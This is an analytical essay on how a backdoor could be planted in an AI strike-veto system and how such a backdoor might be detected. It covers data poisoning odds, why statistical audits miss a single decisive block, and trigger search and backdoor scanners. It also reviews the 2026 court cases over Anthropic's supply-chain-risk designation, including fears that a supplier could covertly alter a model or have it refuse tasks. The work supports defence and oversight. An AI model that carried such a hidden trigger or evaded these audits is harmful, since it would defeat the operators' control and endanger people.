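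The cipher-machine case shows how an attacker could gain access to a machine veto by owning its supplier. Such an attacker doesn't have to intercept an update or bribe a labeller, and every signature on the product is genuine. The case is much weaker evidence about whether staff would notice a planted block. A weakened cipher machine still delivers the right message to the right embassy, so its users never see it fail, but a planted block stops a strike that somebody wanted.

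### Two alleged kill switches

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that international inspectors later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria's air defences did not stop them. The following year the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported speculation that chips in a Syrian radar had contained a hidden kill switch to disable it remotely. Other reports described jamming, an intrusion into the air-defence network and a strike on a radar site. Nobody has published physical evidence of a kill switch, and the other explanations are enough to explain why the defences failed.

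Claims that the F-35 fighter had a kill switch spread in March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine. Politicians and commentators in Europe asked whether Washington could disable jets it had sold to its allies, and a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumour. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that no kill switch existed, and Belgian and Swiss defence officials also rejected the claim. No evidence of a kill switch has emerged since.

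The jets' owners do depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. Washington could make the jets less useful over weeks or months by withholding these, but everyone would know who had done it. Neither story is a precedent for a planted block, but the Syrian one shows how quickly people can suspect sabotage when a failure is unexplained, so they may not always assume an ordinary fault.

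### Jamming, decoys and total shutdown

An attacker who wants to protect a missile brigade has simpler options than a backdoor. Jamming drowns out the radio signals that a weapon uses to navigate or communicate. Decoys draw fire away from the real target. A total shutdown disables the enemy's targeting system, or the veto within it, for every strike.

In the table, deniability means that the victim doesn't know there was an attack, not just that the victim can't prove who was responsible. The entries are judgements based on the cases above and on general military experience, since nobody has compared these methods in a trial.

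| Method | Deniability | Repeat use | Cost | Certainty of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted block | High while blocks are few and their reasons look plausible | Until someone checks the reasons or replaces the model | High, with access needed long in advance | Low, because the attacker can hardly test it |
| Jamming | Low, since the victim can detect the signal and often locate its source | Yes, until the victim changes its equipment | Moderate, and the jammer becomes a target | High against weapons that rely on radio signals, low against others |
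| Decoys | Good until someone inspects the wreckage | Yes, though the enemy learns to recognise them | Low | Moderate |
| Total shutdown | Very low | Usually once | High for access, but less for precision | High, for a short time |

Recent wars offer plenty of support for sceptics who think the cheap methods are enough. In 2024 The Washington Post reported Ukrainian assessments that Russian jamming had made GPS-guided Excalibur shells miss so often that Ukrainian troops stopped using them. Serbian forces in Kosovo drew NATO bombs onto dummy tanks in 1999. In February 2022, about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on the Viasat network. Victims noticed at once, and Western governments publicly blamed Russia within three months. The attack had served its purpose by then, and Russia had little need to hide its role when it was about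 to invade.

A rough calculation shows how the steps behind a planted block reduce its chances. Suppose the attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting the poisoned data into the right dataset, the backdoor has a 50 percent chance of surviving later training, the model recognises the brigade 80 percent of the time, and staff accept the warning half the time. The chance that a given strike stops because of the backdoor is

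0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10

These figures are invented and fairly generous to the attacker, yet they give only a 10 percent chance of success after years of preparation. An inflatable decoy launcher might offer better odds within a week.

Stuxnet's builders reduced this kind of uncertainty by testing. Langner concludes that they must have had a working copy of an Iranian centrifuge cascade, running on real uranium gas. But almost any change to the plant's configuration could have made the first attack fail, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade. Someone who tampers with a veto has a similar problem each time the other side retrains the model, and probably has no copy of the full system to test on.

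An intruder with access to targeting software could also use it to read the enemy's plans. Crypto AG's owners collected intelligence for decades because they never made the machines fail. Every strike the intruder blocks could expose that access, so an intelligence service might well object to risking it over a few launchers.

Stuxnet is the best argument on the other side. According to Langner, its makers could have destroyed the centrifuges outright but chose to damage them slowly. He estimates that outright destruction would have delayed the programme no longer than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet, because Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock. Likewise, if a veto blocked every strike, a commander could rely on people instead, and blocking only selected strikes avoids provoking that response. But the Stuxnet campaign later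 moved from stealth to a cruder, more visible attack.

The choice also depends on the weapon. A missile that finds its target with its own camera and computer has no radio link to jam, and a good enough sensor may recognize an inflatable launcher as a decoy. If such a missile also carried a binding veto, which so far exists only on paper or in prototypes, tampering with the veto would become more attractive, particularly to an attacker who needed to protect one unit for a few hours.

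## Can the law tell sabotage from open refusal?

In 2026 the US government treated the openly stated limits of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, as a threat to the government's supply chain. Anthropic's customer was the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. This case is nearly the reverse of a planted block, where an adversary hides a limit and the victim mistakes it for caution.

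The dispute was about contract terms and about refusals that Anthropic had trained into its models. It did not involve a strike veto, and nobody found a backdoor in Claude. Among the four causes of a false veto, Anthropic's limits belong with the restrictions that a supplier builds in openly. But two courts had to decide when a supplier's limit counts as a supply-chain risk, and they applied different tests.

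### The demand for "any lawful use"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public history of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the department had dedicated versions called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed work such as foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

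In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that demand general policy in a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

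A supplier's limit that caused a false veto would conflict with this policy. But the policy works through contracts, so it doesn't bind an adversary who tampers with someone else's model.

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and he later publicly accused the company of trying to seize such power. He meant a company's say over how the military uses its product, not software that checks a strike. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713.

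### The government's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the department had crossed one of its limits. He also warned that the department would be running a "black box", a model whose workings it can't inspect and which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that a government lawyer described the worry as the company going beyond raising objections and manipulating the software.

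The government pointed to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

The second incident concerned an overseas military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to another software supplier. He did not identify anything the company did to stop it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that he had no objection. The episode still left officials uncertain whether Claude would work when they needed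 it.

Michael also described a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic told officials they would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. The arrangement resembles the red card in a coalition air campaign, except that the person answering would work for a company rather than an allied government.

The government's argument does not depend on the supplier acting in bad faith. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the only outside brief filed on the government's side in the Washington case. The brief argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. A commander whose strike was blocked would probably agree, because the target launcher can escape regardless of the supplier's motive.

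### What Anthropic could control

Anthropic replied that it had no access to the deployed model, so it could not see the department's requests to Claude, change the model or switch it off. It could replace a model only by training a new one, which the department and outside cloud companies would test before approving. The two military limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but it could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores.

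On appeal, the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed instead that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. Michael had objected to this too. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes him complaining that a company's policy preference was "baked into the model".

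Both descriptions can be true, because some of Anthropic's limits were in a contract and others were in the model's weights. The majority reasoned that a company able to train refusals could also train a model to enforce its contract terms. The case came closest to addressing a false veto when, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports, the court found it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

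The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were describing the threat as a poisoned update.

This was technically the better argument, because someone who trains a backdoor into a model before delivery needs no access to it afterwards. Anthropic's evidence about access therefore did not rule a backdoor out. But the government had no evidence that Anthropic had planted one or planned to. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

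The concession helped Anthropic, but it also implies that the department's other models carry the same risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. An "any lawful use" clause in these companies' contracts would not reveal a backdoor in their models. The government's lawyers came close to this point when they argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance, whatever its contract said.

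A supplier's public objections are also poor evidence that it is planning secret sabotage. They may show a motive, but a supplier that meant to plant a block would do better to sign the contract and avoid attention. Crypto AG, for example, kept customers who had doubts by reassuring them.

### A test of intent

Congress passed the law that became section 3252 after concerns in 2010 about attacks through the global technology industry. The section defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, so as to spy on it or degrade how it works. National security systems include those used to command and control forces, as well as equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, so a strike veto would almost certainly qualify.

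On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the statute is aimed at covert acts or hacks, not at open positions on contract terms, and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. She found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models.

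Lin also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. About a week before the designation, Hegseth had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against particular agencies. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

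The ruling is less useful for judging whether anyone could detect a backdoor. Lin relied partly on Anthropic's evidence that the department's tests would be enough to find vulnerabilities the company had introduced. The government did not rebut this evidence, so the court could accept it, but realistic test prompts could easily miss a dormant backdoor.

### A test of effect

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition refers to "any person", while the older law refers to an adversary. It lists similar hostile acts and adds the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

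On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under this statute by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, treated training Claude to refuse tasks as manipulation of its design and operation. The two judges did not think "manipulation" required a bad motive. RedState quotes Katsas as writing that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that manipulation of Claude was a "certainty" and no longer merely a risk.

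The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to the rehearing petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Almost any training would fit that definition. The statute's main limits are instead that the head of a department must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

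The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also took the earlier refusals into account, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

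Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that a US company openly building safety restrictions into its products is a different matter. In her view, the ruling leaves a contractor to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat. "I cannot agree that this is the scenario the Congress had in mind," she wrote, as quoted by MeriTalk. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, reports that she had already spoken of "spectacular overreach" by the department at the hearing in May. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

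The majority said that its decision was compatible with the California one because the statutes use different words. The wording explains why the courts read "supply-chain risk" differently, but they also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it had retaliated for criticism, while the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential.

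### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the same panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

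Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November, no rehearing decision or settlement had become public. In California, the government had appealed against an earlier, temporary order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

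The exclusion remains in force for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating it as binding, even though Anthropic won under the other statute.

### How the tests would treat a planted block

No court has applied either statute to a strike veto. The table gives the likely results if each court's reading stands.

| Why the veto blocks a lawful strike | Section 3252, a test of intent | Section 4713, a test of effect |
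|---|---|---|
| An adversary planted a backdoor | Covered | Covered |
| The supplier built in a limit and disclosed it | Not covered | Covered |
| The supplier built in a limit secretly, for moral reasons | Arguable, if the supplier counts as an adversary | Covered |
| The model learned a false association by accident | Not covered | Unclear, since nobody set out to change how it works |

Both statutes would cover the altered model in the missile-launcher case, but no one could apply them until someone suspected tampering. Lawyers would then need engineers or investigators to establish whether anyone had changed the model, and neither statute provides a method for doing that.

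The effect test would be easier to use after a suspicious block. Officials could remove the supplier's product without first proving who had tampered with it or why, since that proof might take years. But the test could also apply to a supplier whose veto had no backdoor and simply blocked more strikes than commanders liked. A company that feared exclusion might make its veto less strict, which would put civilians at greater risk.

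Exclusion can remove a backdoor that nobody has found, because it removes the whole model, provided that the replacement doesn't contain the same poisoned data. But it is slow. The department gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and The Hans India reports that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System. Michael acknowledged that removing it was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop". A backdoor planted to block strikes on the first night of a war would have blocked them long before the 180 days were up.

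## Could the record of past vetoes reveal tampering?

Neither supply-chain statute helps until somebody suspects tampering. One blocked strike gives little reason for suspicion, but a record of many proposed strikes might give more. If a veto stops 4 percent of all proposed strikes but every proposed strike on one missile brigade, anyone who sorts the log by brigade will see the difference.

### What the log would need to hold

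The log needs an entry for every proposed strike, including those the veto allowed, because nobody can calculate a block rate from the blocks alone. Each entry should contain:

- the proposed strike, with the target, its unit if known, the place, the time and the weapon
- the evidence the veto saw, meaning the images or reports themselves, and the versions of the model, no-strike list and settings in use
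- the veto's decision and its stated reason
- any override, with the officer's name and grounds
- a later human judgement of whether the block was right.

The evidence behind a veto is the easiest part of the record to lose. If staff save only the message "clinic within 150 metres" and somebody later edits the no-strike list, an investigator can't tell whether the clinic came from a list entry or from the model.

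The reason given for each veto is worth recording, but it needs checking. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to repeat Wikipedia articles and recorded which ones they refused. In the first run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 103 of the 166 refusals cited the length of the text. When the team shortened such texts, the model still refused some of them as too long, although it repeated many longer articles.

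The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons already calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, goes further and recommends that operators, commanders and legal advisers document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review.

Record-keeping in 2022 fell far short of this. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes US commands keeping data on civilian harm in separate spreadsheets. One officer knew that data was missing but couldn't say how much, and in another case reviewers had no access to the classified network that held the damage assessment. A RAND researcher told Army Times (2022) that the data management was "a hot mess", with no central system for analysis. Those records concerned strikes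 that had gone ahead and might have killed civilians, and forces have less reason to keep good records of strikes they cancelled.

### Eight blocks in a thousand strikes

Suppose an honest veto blocks 4 percent of proposed strikes. Out of 1,000 it will block 40 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of

√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6.2

Suppose that eight of the 1,000 strikes are on the missile brigade. A tampered veto that blocks all eight and treats the other 992 normally would block about 48 strikes in total. That is 1.2 standard deviations above the average of 40 for an untampered veto, which would itself block 48 or more in roughly one of every nine batches of 1,000. If the brigade continued to supply the same share of targets, it would take about 5,900 strikes for the excess to reach three standard deviations. Even then, a small rise in the veto's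 normal block rate, from 4 to 4.8 percent, would explain the excess.

The brigade's own record looks completely different. The chance that an honest veto would block all eight strikes, at 4 percent each, is

0.04⁸ ≈ 0.0000000000066

or about 7 in a trillion. The backdoor doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. If it blocked only six of the eight, an honest veto would still do as much only once in about 9 million times.

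The total number of vetoes is more useful for detecting clumsy tampering. If the tampering spilled over to other strikes at the 4.7 percent rate that Huang and colleagues found on exam questions, the veto would block about 45 more of them, and the total would rise above 90.

Blocked strikes against the brigade are weaker evidence of tampering if an untampered veto would often block such strikes anyway. If the brigade parks its launchers beside hospitals, and an untampered veto blocks half of the strikes there, the chance that it blocks all eight is 0.5⁸, or 0.4 percent. An analyst who searched 1,000 such classes of target, each with eight strikes, would by chance find about four with every strike blocked.

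The table applies the same calculation to the settings used earlier for a single block. Its last column corrects for the search in the simplest way, by dividing the usual 5 percent limit by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a result counts only if it would occur by chance less than 0.005 percent of the time.

| Setting | Honest veto blocks | Chance of 8 blocks out of 8 | Unbroken run of blocks needed to stand out among 1,000 classes |
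|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 2% | 3 in 100 trillion | 3 |
| All strikes together | 4% | 7 in a trillion | 4 |
| Edge of a town | 10% | 1 in 100 million | 5 |
| Town centre | 20% | 3 in a million | 7 |
| Beside a hospital | 50% | 0.4% | 15 |

All of this works only if the log records the brigade. Suppose it recorded only the type of launcher, and the force proposed 100 strikes on launchers of that type, including the eight. The tampered veto would block about 12 of the 100, while an untampered one would block about four. An untampered veto would have about a 0.07 percent chance of blocking 12 or more, but a search through 1,000 groups of that size would find such a result by luck about half the time. A trigger that nobody records, such as a mark painted on the vehicles, would be even harder to find this way.

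### Searching every group

An analyst doesn't know in advance which group of targets to examine. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) describes a method for searching the possible groups. If there are four features, such as target type, region, time of day and weapon, and each has five values, there are about a million possible groups, because a group can include any combination of values for each feature. The method, a form of scan statistic, finds approximately the most unusual group without checking every one.

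The scan needs an estimate of how likely an honest veto was to block each strike. For each group, it compares the explanation that these estimates are right with the explanation that the odds of a block in that group are higher than estimated by some constant factor. The group's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the record is under the second explanation, using the factor that best fits the record. The score for the brigade would be 8 × ln(1/0.04), or about 25.8. The score for strikes beside a hospital would be 8 × ln 2, or about 5.5.

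The highest of a million scores will be large even if nobody has tampered with the veto, so the analyst needs a comparison. Zhang and Neill simulate many records in which the estimates are correct, run the whole search on each, and keep the top score. If only one simulated record in a hundred has a top score as high as the real record's, luck is a poor explanation. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) corrects for its search in a similar way, using shuffled data.

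Zhang and Neill tried the scan on 6,172 records from COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. The scan found no significant bias by race, which had been the focus of public debate, but it picked out 202 women charged with minor offences whose risk scores fell in certain bands. The predictions implied that 38 percent of them would reoffend, but 21 percent did. This result is encouraging because a planted block could also affect a group that nobody had thought to check.

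In tests on artificial data, though, a standard regression method did better than the scan when the bias was concentrated in one combination of features. The scan did better when the bias was spread over several related combinations, detecting it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the regression. A backdoor for a single brigade is closer to the concentrated case, so the scan may have no clear advantage in finding it.

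Drug regulators use a related method, the tree-based scan statistic. It arranges diagnoses in a hierarchy, looks for excess risk on every branch, and adjusts for the hundreds or thousands of overlapping groups this creates, according to *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration use a version of it to look for unexpected reactions to drugs and vaccines. Armies are also hierarchies, so an analyst could scan batteries, battalions and brigades in the same way. But records of strikes on one brigade would usually be small samples. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review of 44 studies by Li, Gao and colleagues, cites evidence that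 one version can raise inaccurate alerts in small samples, where some background counts are zero.

Another option is to test each group separately and tighten the limit. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of content moderation software, tests every pair of groups this way, because the largest gap among many may be noise. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a looser correction that caps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. Its proof assumes that the groups don't overlap, but a night strike on a launcher beside a river belongs to at least three groups.

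If an analyst skips these corrections, readers may wonder whether the analyst picked out the worst results, as Lawfare did about CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of context and place names. At an uncorrected 5 percent threshold, about six of them would look significant by chance, although chance could hardly explain a refusal rate of 45 percent.

### Innocent causes of a cluster

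The figure of 7 in a trillion is the chance that an untampered veto would produce this record if it blocked each strike independently at a rate of 4 percent, not the chance that the veto is untampered.

Courts have made this mistake with nurses. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes the case of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk. She was convicted of murder after a trial witness put the chance of so many deaths on her shifts at 1 in 342 million. Statisticians later showed that the chance might have been as high as 1 in 25, and a court acquitted her in 2010. The report also has an example with nearly the same numbers as the strike log. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance of eight or more on any particular day is below 1 percent, but the chance that at least one day has that many is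 above 93 percent.

A shared cause can also produce a cluster without any crime. A nurse came under suspicion after a series of baby deaths in Toronto, but people later discovered that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. One outdated record of a clinic beside the brigade's base could likewise cause all eight blocks. The analyst would then have one mistake to explain instead of eight, so multiplying 0.04 by itself eight times would be wrong. The same applies if a commander submits the same strike eight times.

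An unusual block rate is still a good reason to investigate. Green and colleagues recount that statisticians thought monitoring death rates would have raised the alarm about Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients, years before his arrest. But the prosecution also had altered wills and falsified medical records. For a veto, the corresponding evidence would be the saved images, the edit history of the no-strike list and the model itself. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) similarly treats its flags as signs of where to look, not as proof that a model is unsafe.

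England's hospitals provide evidence of what such investigations find. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined a system that sends an alert when deaths for one diagnosis or procedure exceed the expected number. The regulator pursued 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69 percent of cases and data coding errors in 50 percent, with some cases showing both. These figures probably overstate how useful the alerts were, since hospitals investigated themselves and a close look at any set of patient notes may find something to improve. Hospitals thought the failings might have affected patients in only 25 percent of cases.

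The hospital system would probably have missed the brigade. It withholds an alert when the expected number of deaths is below five, to avoid reacting to tiny numbers. Eight strikes at 4 percent give an expected 0.3 blocks, and even at 50 percent only four. The system is also slow, as the hospitals' reviews of patient notes took a median of 364 days. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that, according to a US official, Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. A force could accumulate the whole record in this example within a day or two of fighting.

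### Blind review of blocked strikes

By reviewing a random sample of blocked strikes, people can measure how often the veto was wrong to block. Suppose they judge that one in ten ordinary blocks was mistaken, but that seven of the eight blocked strikes on the brigade were. At the ordinary error rate, the chance of seven or more mistakes in eight blocks is about 7 in 10 million. This comparison works even if an honest veto would block half of all strikes, because it doesn't require an estimate of the honest block rate, which is usually the least reliable part of such a calculation.

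A random sample of 12 of the 48 blocks would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the eight. With so few blocks, a force could review them all, but sampling would save a lot of work over a long campaign. Random selection matters because commanders would otherwise mostly refer blocks that had annoyed them, leaving no fair comparison with the rest.

The reviewers should not know what the veto decided. Green and colleagues cite an experiment in which forensic pathologists were more or less likely to call a child's death a homicide depending on the child's race and who had been caring for the child. They recommend that a lead investigator know the whole case and pass specialists only what they need. In a review of past vetoes, the lead investigator would remove the decision and the brigade's name from each case, and mix in strikes that the veto had allowed, so reviewers couldn't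 assume every case was a block. Two reviewers would judge each case separately.

It may be impossible to blind reviewers fully, because a photograph of the launcher may reveal its unit. Some American pathologists also object to blinding because context could always be relevant to their judgement, and a targeting officer could say the same about an enemy's habits. Reviewers also need evidence that the veto did not rely on. If the veto relied on a no-strike list containing a fictitious clinic, reviewers who consult the same list will approve the block.

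### Missing outcomes, changing behaviour and secrecy

When a veto blocks a strike, no one learns what the strike would have done, just as a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines it with a second problem that also applies to vetoes, which is that people change their behaviour in response to decisions.

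Overrides show what happened in a few cases, but officers override the vetoes they already doubt, so those cases don't represent the rest. An officer may also have known something that nobody logged. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that this makes it harder to compare an algorithm with the people who made the decisions.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose using consistent agreement among experts as a partial substitute for the missing outcomes. If every reviewer sees bare ground where the veto reported a clinic, the force can treat the block as wrong. Reviewers are more likely to disagree about whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. Excluding disputed cases would make the results more reliable but would also remove those in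 which a planted block is hardest to recognise.

The enemy's behaviour also changes how often an honest veto blocks strikes. If the brigade moves from the desert into towns after the first week, an honest veto will start blocking many more strikes on it. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by giving chatbots the same versions of the same articles every two weeks. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent across models, but the team could see shifts in single topics, such as an August 2025 rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel. A force could also give its veto a fixed set of cases, but that would test the model rather than examine its wartime record.

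Planners may also stop proposing strikes on one brigade's launchers after three blocks in a row. The log would then show three blocks out of three proposals. At a 4 percent block rate, the probability of that is 0.0064 percent, which is slightly too high to count as significant in a search through 1,000 classes.

Secrecy can break up the pattern in a similar way. If four units each order two of the eight strikes and don't share their logs, each sees only two blocks. The chance of both blocks happening by luck is 0.16 percent, so a search through 1,000 classes with two strikes each would find one or two such cases even without tampering. Someone has to combine the logs to see all eight. Units and allies have a legitimate reason to resist this, because an enemy spy who saw the shared log would learn which targets the force had considered and what it knew about them.

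Even with shared logs, many classes will contain too few strikes to test. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for medical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that too little data is not evidence of equal treatment. Similarly, if a force had tried to strike a brigade only twice, an audit that found nothing unusual would be almost no evidence that the veto treated that brigade like any other.

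### One block at the decisive moment

A backdoor that blocks a single strike leaves no pattern. An attacker might need to protect only one launcher, for an hour on the first night of a war. An untampered veto blocks about 40 of every 1,000 strikes, so the planted block would be one of 41. A random review of 12 of those blocks would have a 29 percent chance of including it. Reviewers who found it would probably record it as an ordinary false veto, and the launcher would have fired long before then.

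Good records therefore limit how often an attacker can use a backdoor without being noticed. If an untampered check blocks 4 percent of strikes, a fourth consecutive block on the brigade would stand out even in a search through 1,000 classes, so an attacker could not quietly protect the brigade for a whole campaign. The first block would still succeed. After that, the log would be useful mainly for the saved input, which engineers could run through the model again.

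## Could testing or inspecting the model find the backdoor?

Engineers who have the saved input from a blocked strike can run it through the model again with one detail changed. In the missile-launcher case, they would replace only the brigade's name in the report with another brigade's. If the model no longer reports the clinic, it is responding to the brigade's name.

Testers can do the same with invented cases before a war. Suppose they write 20 reports about depots that an untampered veto would clear, and then add the brigade's name to each. A backdoor that works 95 percent of the time would block about 19 of them, while an untampered veto with a 4 percent error rate would block about one. The testers don't have to decide whether any of the strikes would be lawful, because they only check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

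Testers have to keep the legally relevant facts the same in each pair. A school may be empty in August, so changing the date can properly change the answer. Arkin's governor takes the target's importance into account, so changing the unit can also properly change its answer. Images are harder to pair than reports, because editing a vehicle's markings in a photograph may itself cause a detector to make mistakes.

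A changed answer also doesn't prove sabotage, because the model may have learned an accidental shortcut. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) measures one such effect by comparing how often filters refuse harmless inputs that do and don't contain words common in attacks on chatbots.

### Too many triggers to try

Suppose a veto receives four details about each strike: one of 500 enemy units, one of 1,000 places, one of 365 dates and one of five alert levels. At one test per second,

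- trying each value alone takes 1,870 tests, or about half an hour,
- trying every pair of values takes about 1.06 million tests, or 12 days, and
- trying every full combination takes 912.5 million tests, or 29 years.

A thousand copies of the model could finish even the longest of these in under two weeks. It is much harder to find a trigger that isn't on the testers' list, such as an odd phrase in a report. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 word fragments, so a phrase of five fragments has at least 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible forms. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. A trigger could also be a mark painted on a launcher, which could have any shape, colour or position.

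Testers may not need the exact trigger, though. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried fragments of a five-part trigger on models they had backdoored themselves. In the smallest model, a single fragment activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and the team warns that an attacker could use extra training to stop a backdoor from responding to inexact versions of the trigger.

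### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues also built a scanner that searches the model for the trigger and needs no prior information about what the trigger is or does. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples unusually well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It then picks out recurring text and places each candidate trigger in front of ordinary questions.

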